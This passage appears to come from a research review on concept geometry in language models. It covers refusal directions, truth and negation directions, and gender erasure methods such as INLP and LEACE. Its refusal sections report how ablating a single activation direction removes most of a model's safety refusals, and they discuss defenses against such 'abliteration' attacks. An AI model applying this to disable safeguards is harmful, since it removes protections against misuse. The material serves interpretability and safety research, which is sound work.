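The result for the base model is weaker than it seems, because that model rarely refused and ablation had few refusals to remove. Adding the direction is a better test, and Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran it on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. Adding the difference in means computed from the base model itself raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%, so a base model can contain a direction that triggers refusal.

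Stable rank doesn't fully determine how well ablation works. At the checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning onwards, the directions were closely aligned and the stable ranks largely overlapped, but ablation removed substantially fewer refusals just after supervised fine-tuning than it did later. Du and colleagues found a wider gap between two chat models built on Llama-3.1-8B. In one that had only supervised fine-tuning, ablating its own direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 99% to 79%. In Meta's fully trained Instruct model, the same procedure reduced them from 98% to 1%. Ablating the first model's direction from the Instruct model reduced refusals to 36%, so the gap wasn't simply due to a bad direction. The first model may have had other ways to refuse, or a signal strong enough to survive the ablation.

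In the finished OLMo model, Labunets subtracted the average harmless activation from the activation for each harmful request. The resulting vectors had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, far below the 60 that the number of prompts would allow. If the averages of the two groups differ by a vector d and the harmful requests have internal spread Σ, the stable rank is roughly

1 + (total variance in Σ) / |d|²

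when d is long. As with the first principal component in the 2024 study, a low value may therefore mean only that the two groups lie far apart, and Labunets cautions that stable rank does not measure causal strength.

If training on refusals produced this geometry, the activation changes from single training steps should resemble it, and they partly do. At layer 7, steps towards a refusal moved activations along the refusal direction, while steps towards random English words or towards the answers given after ablation moved them the opposite way. The changes also had stable ranks close to those of the refusal activations, but the leading axis of the changes had an average cosine of only 0.56 with the refusal direction. Labunets then removed the averages and compared the remaining subspaces. At the last layer, the refusal steps matched the refusal activations better than the control steps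 did, but at layer 7 the overlap was lower and depended more on the dataset than on the kind of response.

These steps start from a model that already refuses, and so already has a direction that makes refusal words more likely. A training step towards a refusal word would probably use that direction, however it arose. The match is therefore compatible with Labunets' account but doesn't establish that first-word training created the direction.

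Two experiments varied the openings. In the first, Labunets left the model unchanged and chose nine sets of 80 harmful requests. The number of different openings among the dataset's refusals ranged from 1 to 16 across the sets. Sets with more openings had higher stable ranks, and for these sets ablating one direction changed the model's behaviour less. But the sets contained different requests, and requests that receive varied responses may also cover more varied subjects, which would raise Σ, and with it the stable rank, for reasons unrelated to training. The model's own refusals to these requests also opened in far fewer ways than the dataset's.

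The second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the prompts fixed. Labunets fine-tuned the chat model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common openings. By the lemma, the stable rank of the first tokens ranged from 1 to 13.3. Labunets stopped each run at the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions, so that the models had similar refusal rates before ablation. More openings led to a higher stable rank in the activations and a smaller drop in refusals after ablation. At other points in training, the largest drop was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16. In both runs, ablation worked best during a short period of training and less well afterwards, so the length of training also matters.

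This is the best evidence for the account, but it comes from one small model that had already learned to refuse. If the model already used the single opening, fine-tuning could have attached the chemistry questions to the existing refusal direction, while unfamiliar openings might have required something new. Labunets also didn't test ablating several directions, so refusal might still depend on one direction that the difference in means captures less well.

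### Other ways of training refusal

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, fine-tuned three other models, Llama-2-7B-chat and two small Qwen2.5 chat models, to refuse in a different form. The training data paired 4,289 harmful requests with long refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions with normal answers. Each long refusal contained a neutral overview of the topic, followed by a statement declining the request and an ethical reason. The team then edited the weights of the original and retrained models to ablate the most effective refusal direction. After this edit, the original models refused 14 to 21% of harmful requests, while the retrained models refused 91 to 97%.

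An overview of email spoofing opens differently from one of shoplifting, so the result fits Labunets' account. Abu Shairah and colleagues likewise hypothesise that the long refusals spread the safety signal over several dimensions, but they didn't measure how many. They compared their models with the original chat models, which had no extra safety training, so some of the resistance might come from the additional examples. Their main score relied on a language model that judged whether responses were safe, so a retrained model that gave a harmless overview and never declined could have counted as refusing.

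Training on written reasoning also changes how a response begins. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: on example responses, on responses preceded by reasoning about whether the request was safe, and on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In all three models, the refusal directions from training on example responses and on preference pairs were more similar to each other than to the direction from training on reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the length of the difference in means, relative to the activations, peaked in the middle layers after training on example responses or preference pairs, but rose gradually across layers after training on reasoning.

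Nguyen and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on the training method as well as the data. But adding reasoning also changes the text, including its first words, so Labunets' account could explain the difference too. The preference method also used a different set of prompts. The team computed only one direction per layer, so their results show that the direction moved, but not whether refusal took up more dimensions.

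Pan and colleagues come closer to measuring dimension. They counted the components needed to describe how safety training changed a model's activations, comparing supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. At the last layer, the count fell back to 1 for supervised fine-tuning but continued to rise for DPO. They conjecture that the preference pairs led to more varied outputs. That would fit with openings affecting dimension near the output, though they did not vary the openings to check.

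Another training method, *latent adversarial training*, can concentrate the difference between harmful and harmless requests. It perturbs a model's internal activations during safety training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reports that the first component then accounted for over 54% of the variation between paired harmful and harmless prompts, against 49% and 44% in two comparison models. If these are shares of the squared singular values, the stable rank was just under 1.9, compared with 2.0 and 2.3 for the other two models. The second component's share also grew, from under 5% to about 20%, even though the stable rank fell.

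Researchers disagree about whether spreading safety features across more dimensions is the way to protect them. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) proposes projecting activations onto fewer dimensions during fine-tuning to defend against attacks that exploit linear structure.

### Base models that already refuse

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Base LLMs refuse too* that chat training strengthens a refusal mechanism already present in base models, which have had no safety training. The three base models they tested refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, ablating the refusal direction almost eliminated the base models' refusals, and directions taken from the chat models also worked in the base models. Arditi and colleagues had similarly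 suggested, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, that fine-tuning repurposes an existing direction.

The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web data that predated ChatGPT. It refused about half of the harmful requests, often in short, blunt statements, and ablating one direction did not stop the refusals. The same method did work on Vicuna, a chat model built from LLaMA 1 7B, but only with a direction computed from Vicuna's own activations. Kissane and colleagues suggest that refusal in the base model may not depend on a single direction, though they note that LLaMA 1's weaker general ability could also explain the result.

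These findings would fit Labunets' account if the pretraining data already contained repeated refusals. A commenter on the post pointed out that Qwen2's developers pretrained it partly on text generated by earlier Qwen models and on instruction examples. If the pretraining data for Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 also included many chatbot refusals, the concentration could have begun before chat training, while LLaMA 1 would have learned from more varied text. But stock chatbot refusals are unlikely to explain every case. Pythia 12B, trained on the Pile, a public text collection, refused 13% of harmful requests, and a commenter could find no such refusals in that collection.

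Pretraining can also affect how a model responds to later safety training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model that differed in the last part of pretraining. They refused at similar rates after supervised fine-tuning, but their refusal rates diverged under the same DPO training. This comparison doesn't show whether their refusal directions diverged too.

### A property of the data or of the concept

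The two accounts explain concentration differently. If a base model already has a general feature for harm, safety training can connect that feature to refusal, and varied openings need not add a dimension to the decision. If the model has no such feature, as with ordinary chemistry questions, the repeated opening may be what the examples have in common. Real safety training probably involves both, and the OLMo experiments don't separate their contributions.

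The number of refusal dimensions found in a chat model may partly reflect how its developers taught it to refuse. If one model learned from stock apologies and another from varied explanations, they could refuse the same requests equally often, but suppressing refusal could mean ablating more directions in one than in the other. An experiment on a single finished model therefore can't establish how many dimensions are needed to represent the concept of refusal in general.

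Training differences might also explain some of the disagreement between earlier experiments. In Winninger's tests, ablating the difference in means stopped most refusals in Qwen 2.5 7B but few in Qwen 3 8B, which reasons before it answers and so does not start with a stock apology. But the same ablation worked well on Qwen 3 1.7B, another reasoning model, so the form of the response can't be the only cause of the difference.

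## True and false statements: one direction, a plane or a passing stage

Adding "not" turns a true statement into a false one and a false statement into a true one. Refusal has no such logical structure. Negation is therefore an obvious way to test a proposed truth direction, which should separate true statements from false ones whether or not they are negated. Researchers first reported a single direction, then found that negated statements seemed to need a second. They have since found that whether the second is needed depends on the layer.

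### One direction, and the trouble with "not"

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied LLaMA-2 models with simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. To find where a model stores the truth of a statement, they gave the 13-billion-parameter version a prompt containing the false claim that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Replacing activations at the city's name, the end of the statement or the end of the prompt pushed the model's answer towards "TRUE". Activations at the end of the prompt already encoded the answer, so Marks and Tegmark took the end of the statement as the most likely place for a representation of its truth.

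At that position, true and false statements separated clearly along the top two principal components, and the axis for statements about cities also separated many statements on other subjects. The pair also tested for a truth direction by intervening on the activations, and got models to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The difference-in-means direction affected the outputs more than directions from other probes did.

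Levinstein and Herrmann had shown that an earlier classifier, trained only on affirmative statements, failed on sentences containing "not". Marks and Tegmark plotted how the 13-billion-parameter model represents statements about cities and their negations. The directions from false to true for the two sets were opposite in early layers, roughly perpendicular at layer 12 and aligned in later layers. They proposed that the model represents two features, truth and "close association", such as that between Beijing and China. The two features are positively correlated in affirmative statements and negatively correlated in negated ones, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements can learn either one, which might explain why the earlier classifier failed on negations.

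### A general and a polarity-sensitive direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a two-dimensional account. They took six topics, each with affirmative and negated statements, and recorded activations at the last token in layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. They then approximated each activation as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for that topic and polarity (affirmative or negated), τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true for both polarities. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does so only for affirmative statements, and for negated ones it points the opposite way. Least squares gives both vectors.

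With equal numbers of each kind of statement, the solution is simple. If d_A is the difference in means (true minus false) for affirmative statements and d_N is the same for negated ones, then

t_G = (d_A + d_N)/4 and t_P = (d_A − d_N)/4

Any two non-parallel vectors span a plane, so finding a plane this way is unsurprising. The important questions are whether t_G alone separates true statements from false ones, and whether other kinds of statement require further directions.

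An example with two coordinates shows why a probe can fail. Suppose t_G is (1, 0), t_P is (0, 2) and μ is zero. A probe trained on the two affirmative statements would point along (1, 2).

| Statement | Truth | Activation | Score on the affirmative probe | Score on the general direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | False | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
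| Paris is not in Japan | True | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | False | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative probe gets both negated statements wrong, while the general direction gets all four right. But a second direction does not always cause this failure. If t_P were (0, 1), the affirmative probe would give both negated statements a score of 0, and if it were (0, 0.5), the probe would classify them correctly. In general, a true negated statement scores

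(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

so the outcome depends on which of the two vectors is longer.

The second coordinate in the table is positive for both statements about Paris and France and negative for both about Paris and Japan. It therefore behaves like Marks and Tegmark's "close association" and does not indicate whether a statement contains "not". In a balanced set of statements, truth and association vary independently. By Engels and colleagues' definition, the plane would then reduce to two one-dimensional features rather than being a two-dimensional truth feature.

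One could also describe the plane with one axis for affirmative statements and another for negated ones, then identify which kind a statement is and use the matching axis. The plane is two-dimensional either way, but Bürger and colleagues preferred t_G and t_P because t_G separated true from false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", and t_P did not. That fits the association reading, since 51 and 67 are not associated in the way Paris and France are.

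The team counted dimensions by averaging the true and the false activations for each topic and applying PCA to the averages. One component explained about 60% of the variance for affirmative statements. With negated statements included, two components explained slightly more than 60%, and adding statements with "and" or "or", or statements in German, produced no clear third component. A good deal of the truth-related variance still lay outside the plane. After the team removed the plane from the training activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but the direction it found did not generalise to other topics. Training on conjunctions as well partly restored generalisation, so there may be a small further dimension. The team claims only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

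A classifier built on t_G, with a threshold adjusted for polarity, reached 94% accuracy on topics left out of its training, about the same as logistic regression. In role-played scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding termites, it separated 49 clear lies from 55 clearly honest replies with 94% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 90.5% for the difference in means. The model mostly lied when the scenario gave it a reason to, so a classifier could have detected the incentive rather than the lie. Only six honest replies came from scenarios with an incentive, too few to tell whether it did. All of this evidence comes from reading activations, and the team left interventions on the plane to later work.

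### The plane at different depths

Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there, relative to their spread. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the analysis at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. By the middle layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive one, whose share was falling.

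They also trained probes on affirmative statements about cities and tested them on the negations. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means the probe always ranks false statements above true ones. Between layers 4 and 10, the AUC on negated statements was close to 0, but in the middle layers the same kind of probe worked well.

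The formula for the negated score predicts this sequence. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the variance along each is proportional to its squared length. At layer 7, |t_G|² − |t_P|² is clearly negative, so the probe should reverse on negated statements. At layer 12 the difference is near zero, so the probe should barely separate true negated statements from false ones, which is what Bürger and colleagues found. In later layers the difference becomes positive.

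Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane reflects a stage of transition in the model's processing. The order also makes sense as a computation. A model can retrieve whether Paris and France belong together before it has taken account of "not". Truth is then the product of association and polarity:

τ = (τp) × p

No weighted sum of association and polarity equals their product for all four kinds of statement, so the general direction cannot be just a mixture of the other two, and the model has to compute it in a nonlinear step. On this account, the plane at layer 12 contains both an input to the computation and its result. The measurements only show where activations lie, though, so later layers may still use association even as its share of the variance shrinks.

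Training may follow a similar order. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. In such data, the truth of the earlier text helps predict what follows. The network first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false statements along a linear direction.

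*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) describes a negation direction computed from English text. Adding it flipped polarity in 48 to 100% of cases across models and four languages, and removing it did so in 77 to 99%. One direction is therefore often enough to control negation, though the results don't show how many dimensions the model uses to combine negation with a fact.

### How much a single axis can read

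Even without negation, a probe may read more than one particular axis contains. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, an independent study of 14 small models, used pairs of affirmative statements that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The axis was the leading singular vector of the differences within pairs. For layer 16 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the study compares its AUC with that of a linear probe trained on the whole activation:

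| Statements | Pairs | Single axis | Full probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| CounterFact, a set of often obscure facts | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| CounterFact mixed with TruthfulQA | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 |

Vicidomini infers that truth takes up more dimensions when a model doesn't know the facts, and still more when the facts are of different kinds. The comparison cannot establish this, because the full probe is linear and so also uses a single direction. The gap measures how much worse the leading singular vector performs than a direction trained for the task. When Vicidomini gave a classifier the first two singular directions, its AUC on common facts was 0.931, slightly lower than with one.

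The link to knowledge is also weak. The AUC gap between the probe and the axis grows only from 0.051 on common facts to 0.062 on CounterFact, and the probe removes a smaller share of the axis's shortfall from a perfect AUC on CounterFact (30%) than on common facts (about 82%). Vicidomini measured knowledge as the share of 200 CounterFact prompts that a model completed correctly, and reports that the gap falls as knowledge rises within each model family. The two Llama 3.2 models fit this, but the study's table has exceptions. The Granite model that scored higher on knowledge (34% against 26%) had a slightly larger gap, and the chat version of Gemma 2 2B scored slightly lower than the base version but had a much smaller gap (0.007 against 0.098).

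The choice of token affects the result even more. Vicidomini read activations at the full stop, which is the same in both sentences of a pair. Reading them at the word that differs reduced the average gap across six models from 0.094 to 0.016. This makes truth look almost one-dimensional, but only because the axis picks up which word was used.

The study confirms the reversal under negation in a different model family. At layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an axis derived from affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction had an AUC of 0.954 on the negated statements. In Llama 3.1 8B, the general direction had already become dominant by the middle of the network, so the depth at which this happens seems to vary between models.

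Vicidomini also intervened by removing parts of the MLP outputs in layers after the one where the truth axis worked best. Removing the part along the axis made truth easier to read in later layers in 17 of 18 tests across six models, though AUC rose by only 0.014 on average. Removing a random direction had almost no effect, and removing everything except the part along the axis lowered the later AUC by 0.021 to 0.033 in three models. Later layers apparently turn some content from outside the axis into a truth signal, which a probe at one layer would miss. But these tests still measured a probe's accuracy, so they don't show how the axis affects a model's answers.

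### Statements a model cannot judge

A model may have no basis for calling a statement true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters with true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified the invented ones as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore trained three probes, each separating one class from the other two.

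The probe directions for "true" and "false" were much less opposed than they would be if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one axis, which would give a cosine of −1. Their effective rank averaged 1.93, on a scale where 1 means the two vectors lie on one line and 2 means they are perpendicular. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models encode truth and falsehood asymmetrically and that a third signal marks statements that are neither true nor false.

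The probes' design can produce the first result even if truth and falsehood are exact opposites. Suppose that true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 1.73), forming an equilateral triangle. The second coordinate might represent unfamiliar names. Subtracting the average of the other two classes from each class's position gives (1.5, −0.87) as the direction for "true" and (−1.5, −0.87) for "false", with a cosine of −0.5 between them. Moving the invented statements to (0, 3) makes the two directions perpendicular. The data are therefore better evidence of a signal for unfamiliar statements than of an asymmetry between true and false.

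Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested some directions by steering. They stopped each statement before its final words, shifted the activation along a direction, and measured how much more the probability of the correct ending changed than that of a random ending. The standardised effect was 0.44 for their "true" direction, 0.41 for the direction from Bürger and colleagues' method and 0.16 for the difference in means. This is causal evidence for individual truth directions, but the claim about three signals depends on probes because the test did not cover the "false" and "neither" directions.

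### Truth cones

In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) took the cone method from work on refusal and applied it to simple facts. They asked Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals. They then trained cones so that adding a direction from the cone would turn "No" into "Yes" on false statements, and ablating it would turn "Yes" into "No" on true statements.

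In Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, ablating directions sampled from a five-dimensional cone switched 97 to 100% of the answers. The results were less regular in smaller models. The rate in Gemma 2 2B fell from 100% with a two-dimensional cone to 27% with a five-dimensional one. In Qwen2.5 3B, it fell from 98.6% with one dimension to 45% with two and then rose to 79% with four.

This evidence comes from interventions, but it has the same weakness as the evidence for refusal cones, since a model that uses only one direction can also produce a cone. A single direction already switched 98.6 to 100% of the answers in every model, so a subspace could hardly do better. The training goals would also favour any direction that makes "Yes" more likely than "No", even one unrelated to truth. The team found that other answer words, such as "true" and "false", made no significant difference, but these also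 express agreement or disagreement. Asking whether a statement is false would distinguish a truth direction from a "Yes" direction, because a truth direction should then push the answer towards "No".

Yu and colleagues take the angles between vectors as further evidence of several dimensions. Only the first vector of each cone had a noticeable cosine with the difference in means (0.12 to 0.23 in Gemma 2 9B). The cosines for the other vectors were within about a hundred-millionth of zero, whereas two random vectors in that model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of around 0.02. These much smaller values suggest that the procedure made the other vectors perpendicular to the difference in means, in which case the angles are not evidence about the model. The team found no usable cone for sentiment or toxicity.

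### Changing the prompt, the task and the model

Poulis and colleagues also placed a question, such as "Is the following correct?", before each statement. For simple facts, the probe directions became nearly perpendicular to those found without a question, although different wordings of the question gave similar directions. Probe directions can change with the spread of the activations even if the model's use of them does not, so training a probe on one prompt and testing it on the other is more informative. When tested on statements preceded by a question, probes trained without one lost accuracy sharply in certain layers on city statements and their negations, and did consistently worse on counting tasks.

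The question also improved how well probes transferred between some tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums had an average AUC of 0.96 on simple factual statements without the question and 1.0 with it. For two-step sums, transfer was weak without the question but reached 0.96 with it.

Harder tasks reduced transfer more than the prompt did. One task used statements about how many of five listed cities were in a given country. A probe trained on that task had an AUC of 0.82 on it, while one trained on the two-city version had 0.57. Probes trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums. The harder statements were also longer, so length may explain part of the decline.

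Related studies predict whether a model's own answer is correct, rather than whether a statement in the prompt is true. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that linear classifiers for correctness failed to transfer between tasks, and that combining several probes did not help. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports cosines of at most 0.31 between directions from three question sets in five models. Within a task, the structure may still be simple. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), linear classifiers and classifiers based on the distance to each group's average did about as well as nonlinear ones inside an eight-dimensional subspace.

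*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that a general truth direction exists alongside directions for particular domains, which could explain both the successes and the failures. In its experiments, the domain-specific directions worked better for steering. One explanation it suggests is that a probe can find a general direction by adding up specific ones, while only the specific ones affect the output. The general direction would then help detect false statements but be a poor guide to how the model produces its answers.

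Probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones in both the Llama and Qwen families. This finding holds up best across models, but only up to a certain depth in the network. A general direction for simple facts carries over to new topics, to German and to several model families, but it is weak in early layers, and adding a question or a few steps of reasoning can stop a probe from finding it. The finding that truth is represented in two dimensions holds up least well across models. Bürger and colleagues found similar planes in Gemma, Mistral and other Llama models, but they chose each layer by how well it separated true from false statements, so they may have looked at the same stage of processing each time.

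Steering along a single direction, or ablating it, can change how models treat true and false statements. None of these studies compared ablating the plane with ablating the best single direction at the same layer, so the evidence for a second dimension still comes from reading activations.

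## Gender and other categories: how many dimensions must be erased

Most of the evidence about truth concerns what a probe can detect. Researchers working on gender asked how many directions they had to remove from word representations before a probe could no longer detect gender. Their answers ranged from one to several hundred. Much of the disagreement came from how they chose the directions, and a theorem published in 2023 explains why.

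### A direction from ten word pairs

The work began with word embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of context. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used 300-dimensional vectors trained on Google News. They wanted to remove stereotyped associations, such as "receptionist" with "female", but keep definitional ones, such as "queen" with "female".

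They started from ten pairs of words, including she/he, woman/man and Mary/John. The differences within pairs were not parallel, partly because words have other senses ("to man the station", "to grandfather a regulation"). To find what the differences d₁ to d₁₀ had in common, the team computed the leading eigenvectors of

C = ¼ (d₁d₁ᵀ + … + d₁₀d₁₀ᵀ)

Unlike PCA, this keeps the average difference. The first eigenvector, g, explained most of the variance, whereas for ten random vectors the share explained by each successive eigenvector declined gradually. Bolukbasi and colleagues hypothesised that g captured the gender subspace. Their definitions allow a subspace of any dimension, but they mostly used this one direction. They removed the component along g from the vector of every word that should be neutral, rescaled the result to length one, and adjusted pairs such as grandmother/grandfather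 so that both words were equally far from every neutral word.

For 327 occupation words, the part along the gender direction g averaged only 0.08 of the vector's length. Removing so little leaves most distances between words almost unchanged, and Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that those distances still reveal gender. For example, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, measured along the direction from "she" to "he" in the original vectors, excluding words that are gendered by definition. When they sorted the edited vectors into two clusters without using the labels, the clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before editing. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the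 original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy.

Sorting vectors by the nearer of two centres draws a flat boundary between the two groups, so a linear classifier could also have separated the edited words. This means the team had left a good deal of linear information about gender behind after removing one direction, which suggested that gender had more than one dimension.

### Removing one probe after another

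Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed finding the remaining directions by training probes. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict gender, then projects out the direction of the classifier's weights, so that this classifier gives the same output for every word. It then trains a new classifier on the altered vectors, projects out its direction too, and repeats until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common class. Each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

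A linear classifier trained on GloVe vectors initially separated male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and to 49.3% after 35. Removing the differences between ten hand-picked word pairs lowered it only to 80.7%. For sentence representations from BERT, an early transformer from Google, the researchers used 300 classifiers. They concluded that "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions" span the gender subspace.

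The number of rounds needed to erase gender may exceed the number of dimensions that encode it. Ravfogel and colleagues labelled the GloVe words by how far each vector extends along the direction from "she" to "he", so a single direction determined the label. Other directions also predict the label because words far along this one tend to share other properties, such as an association with sport. The number of rounds also depends on which directions are removed. Suppose that two groups differ on average by the vector (1, 1, 1, …, 1). Each coordinate axis then carries some information about the group, so removing one axis at a time takes as many rounds as there are coordinates, while removing the direction of the difference takes one round.

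*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested the second approach, which it calls Mean Projection. A single projection, removing the direction between the two groups' averages, made gender about as hard for linear classifiers to predict as 35 rounds of INLP did. It also changed the rest of the space less, as measured by the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words.

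### Why a yes-or-no concept takes one dimension

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe can predict a concept better than the best constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. Here a linear probe outputs b + Wx for an activation x, and "better" means a lower expected loss, for a loss that is convex in the output, such as squared error or cross-entropy.

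One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that a probe's average convex loss is at least the loss of its average output. For activations with value i, the average output is b + Wμᵢ, where μᵢ is the mean of those activations. If these means all equal μ, the average output is b + Wμ for every value. A probe that always outputs b + Wμ therefore does at least as well as the original.

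For the other half, suppose that the best constant guess can't be improved under cross-entropy. This guess assigns each value its share pᵢ. If one now lets the output depend on x, the derivative of the average loss with respect to the weights for value i, taken where W is zero, is

pᵢμ − pᵢμᵢ

If this were not zero, a small change in the weights would lower the loss, so μᵢ must equal μ. The covariance between the activation and an indicator that is 1 for value i and 0 otherwise is pᵢ(μᵢ − μ), so the averages are equal exactly when the covariance between activations and labels is zero.

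The k vectors pᵢ(μᵢ − μ) add up to zero, so they span at most k − 1 dimensions. A linear map erases the concept exactly when it sends this whole span to zero, so at most k − 1 dimensions must be erased. Erasing a yes-or-no concept takes one dimension, the difference in means, because it has only two averages. If the averages for "small", "medium" and "large" lay on one line, erasing size would also take only one dimension, even though size has three values.

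INLP needs to erase more dimensions because it removes the direction that best predicts the concept, which is usually different from the direction that separates the label averages. In an example adapted from Belrose and colleagues, a label z and a nuisance variable n are each 1 or −1 and independent of each other, and the activation is (n, z + n). The probe (−1, 1) recovers z exactly because it subtracts n. But the average activations for the two labels are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the direction to remove is (0, 1).

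| z | n | Activation | Probe's direction removed | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, −1) |

After INLP's first round, the averages still differ, and a threshold of 1 on either coordinate classifies three of the four points correctly. The second round removes the only direction left and reduces every activation to (0, 0). This erases the nuisance along with the label, which would be a loss if the nuisance were something useful, such as a person's profession.

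Ordinary ablation of (0, 1) would set the second coordinate to zero, which also erases the label. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear eraser that changes the activations least on average. For a yes-or-no concept with difference in means d and overall covariance Σ, its formula reduces to

x′ = x − d · [(Σ⁻¹d) · (x − μ)] / [d · Σ⁻¹d]

It measures the concept along the probe's direction, Σ⁻¹d, and subtracts along the difference in means, d. In the example, it moves every point by exactly 1, so the average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for ordinary ablation of the second coordinate.

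The difference between the methods grows with the number of values a concept can take. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, from BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left a linear classifier able to predict the tags better than by guessing.

The choice of eraser also changed the apparent results for BERT. Erasing part-of-speech tags with INLP damaged word prediction most at layer 6, whereas erasing them with LEACE had little effect until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. INLP had probably also removed a lot of information unrelated to parts of speech.

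The damage from an ablation depends on how one removes a subspace as well as on its dimension. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B, using LEACE and an older method that orthogonally projects out the same subspace without correcting for correlations or restoring the average. Prediction loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with the older method, which is worse than the 2.90 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Removing random subspaces of the same dimension left the loss at 0.69, though random ablation is a weak control here too. The effect of the removal method also applies to the refusal experiments, where ablation removed the average along with everything else in the subspace.

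### What erasure leaves behind

The theorem implies that erasing a yes-or-no label takes one dimension, or none if the averages are already equal. This holds for any model and any such label, such as gender, harmfulness or whether it rained on the day someone wrote the text. The result therefore answers only one of the questions about dimension, which is how many to remove before linear probes fail.

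In the toy model of weapons and fraud requests, ablating the difference in means meets the theorem's condition, yet it stopped no refusals. Leaving length aside, the ablation leaves weapons requests at (0.5, −0.5) and fraud requests at (−0.5, 0.5), so their average is (0, 0), the same as for harmless requests. A non-linear probe that takes the absolute value of the first coordinate still separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly.

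A linear probe can still beat a constant guess on accuracy, because the theorem covers expected convex loss and accuracy isn't a convex loss. In the same example, a linear rule that labels a request harmful when the first number exceeds 0.25 catches the weapons requests and passes all the harmless ones. If half the requests are harmful, the rule is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUC.

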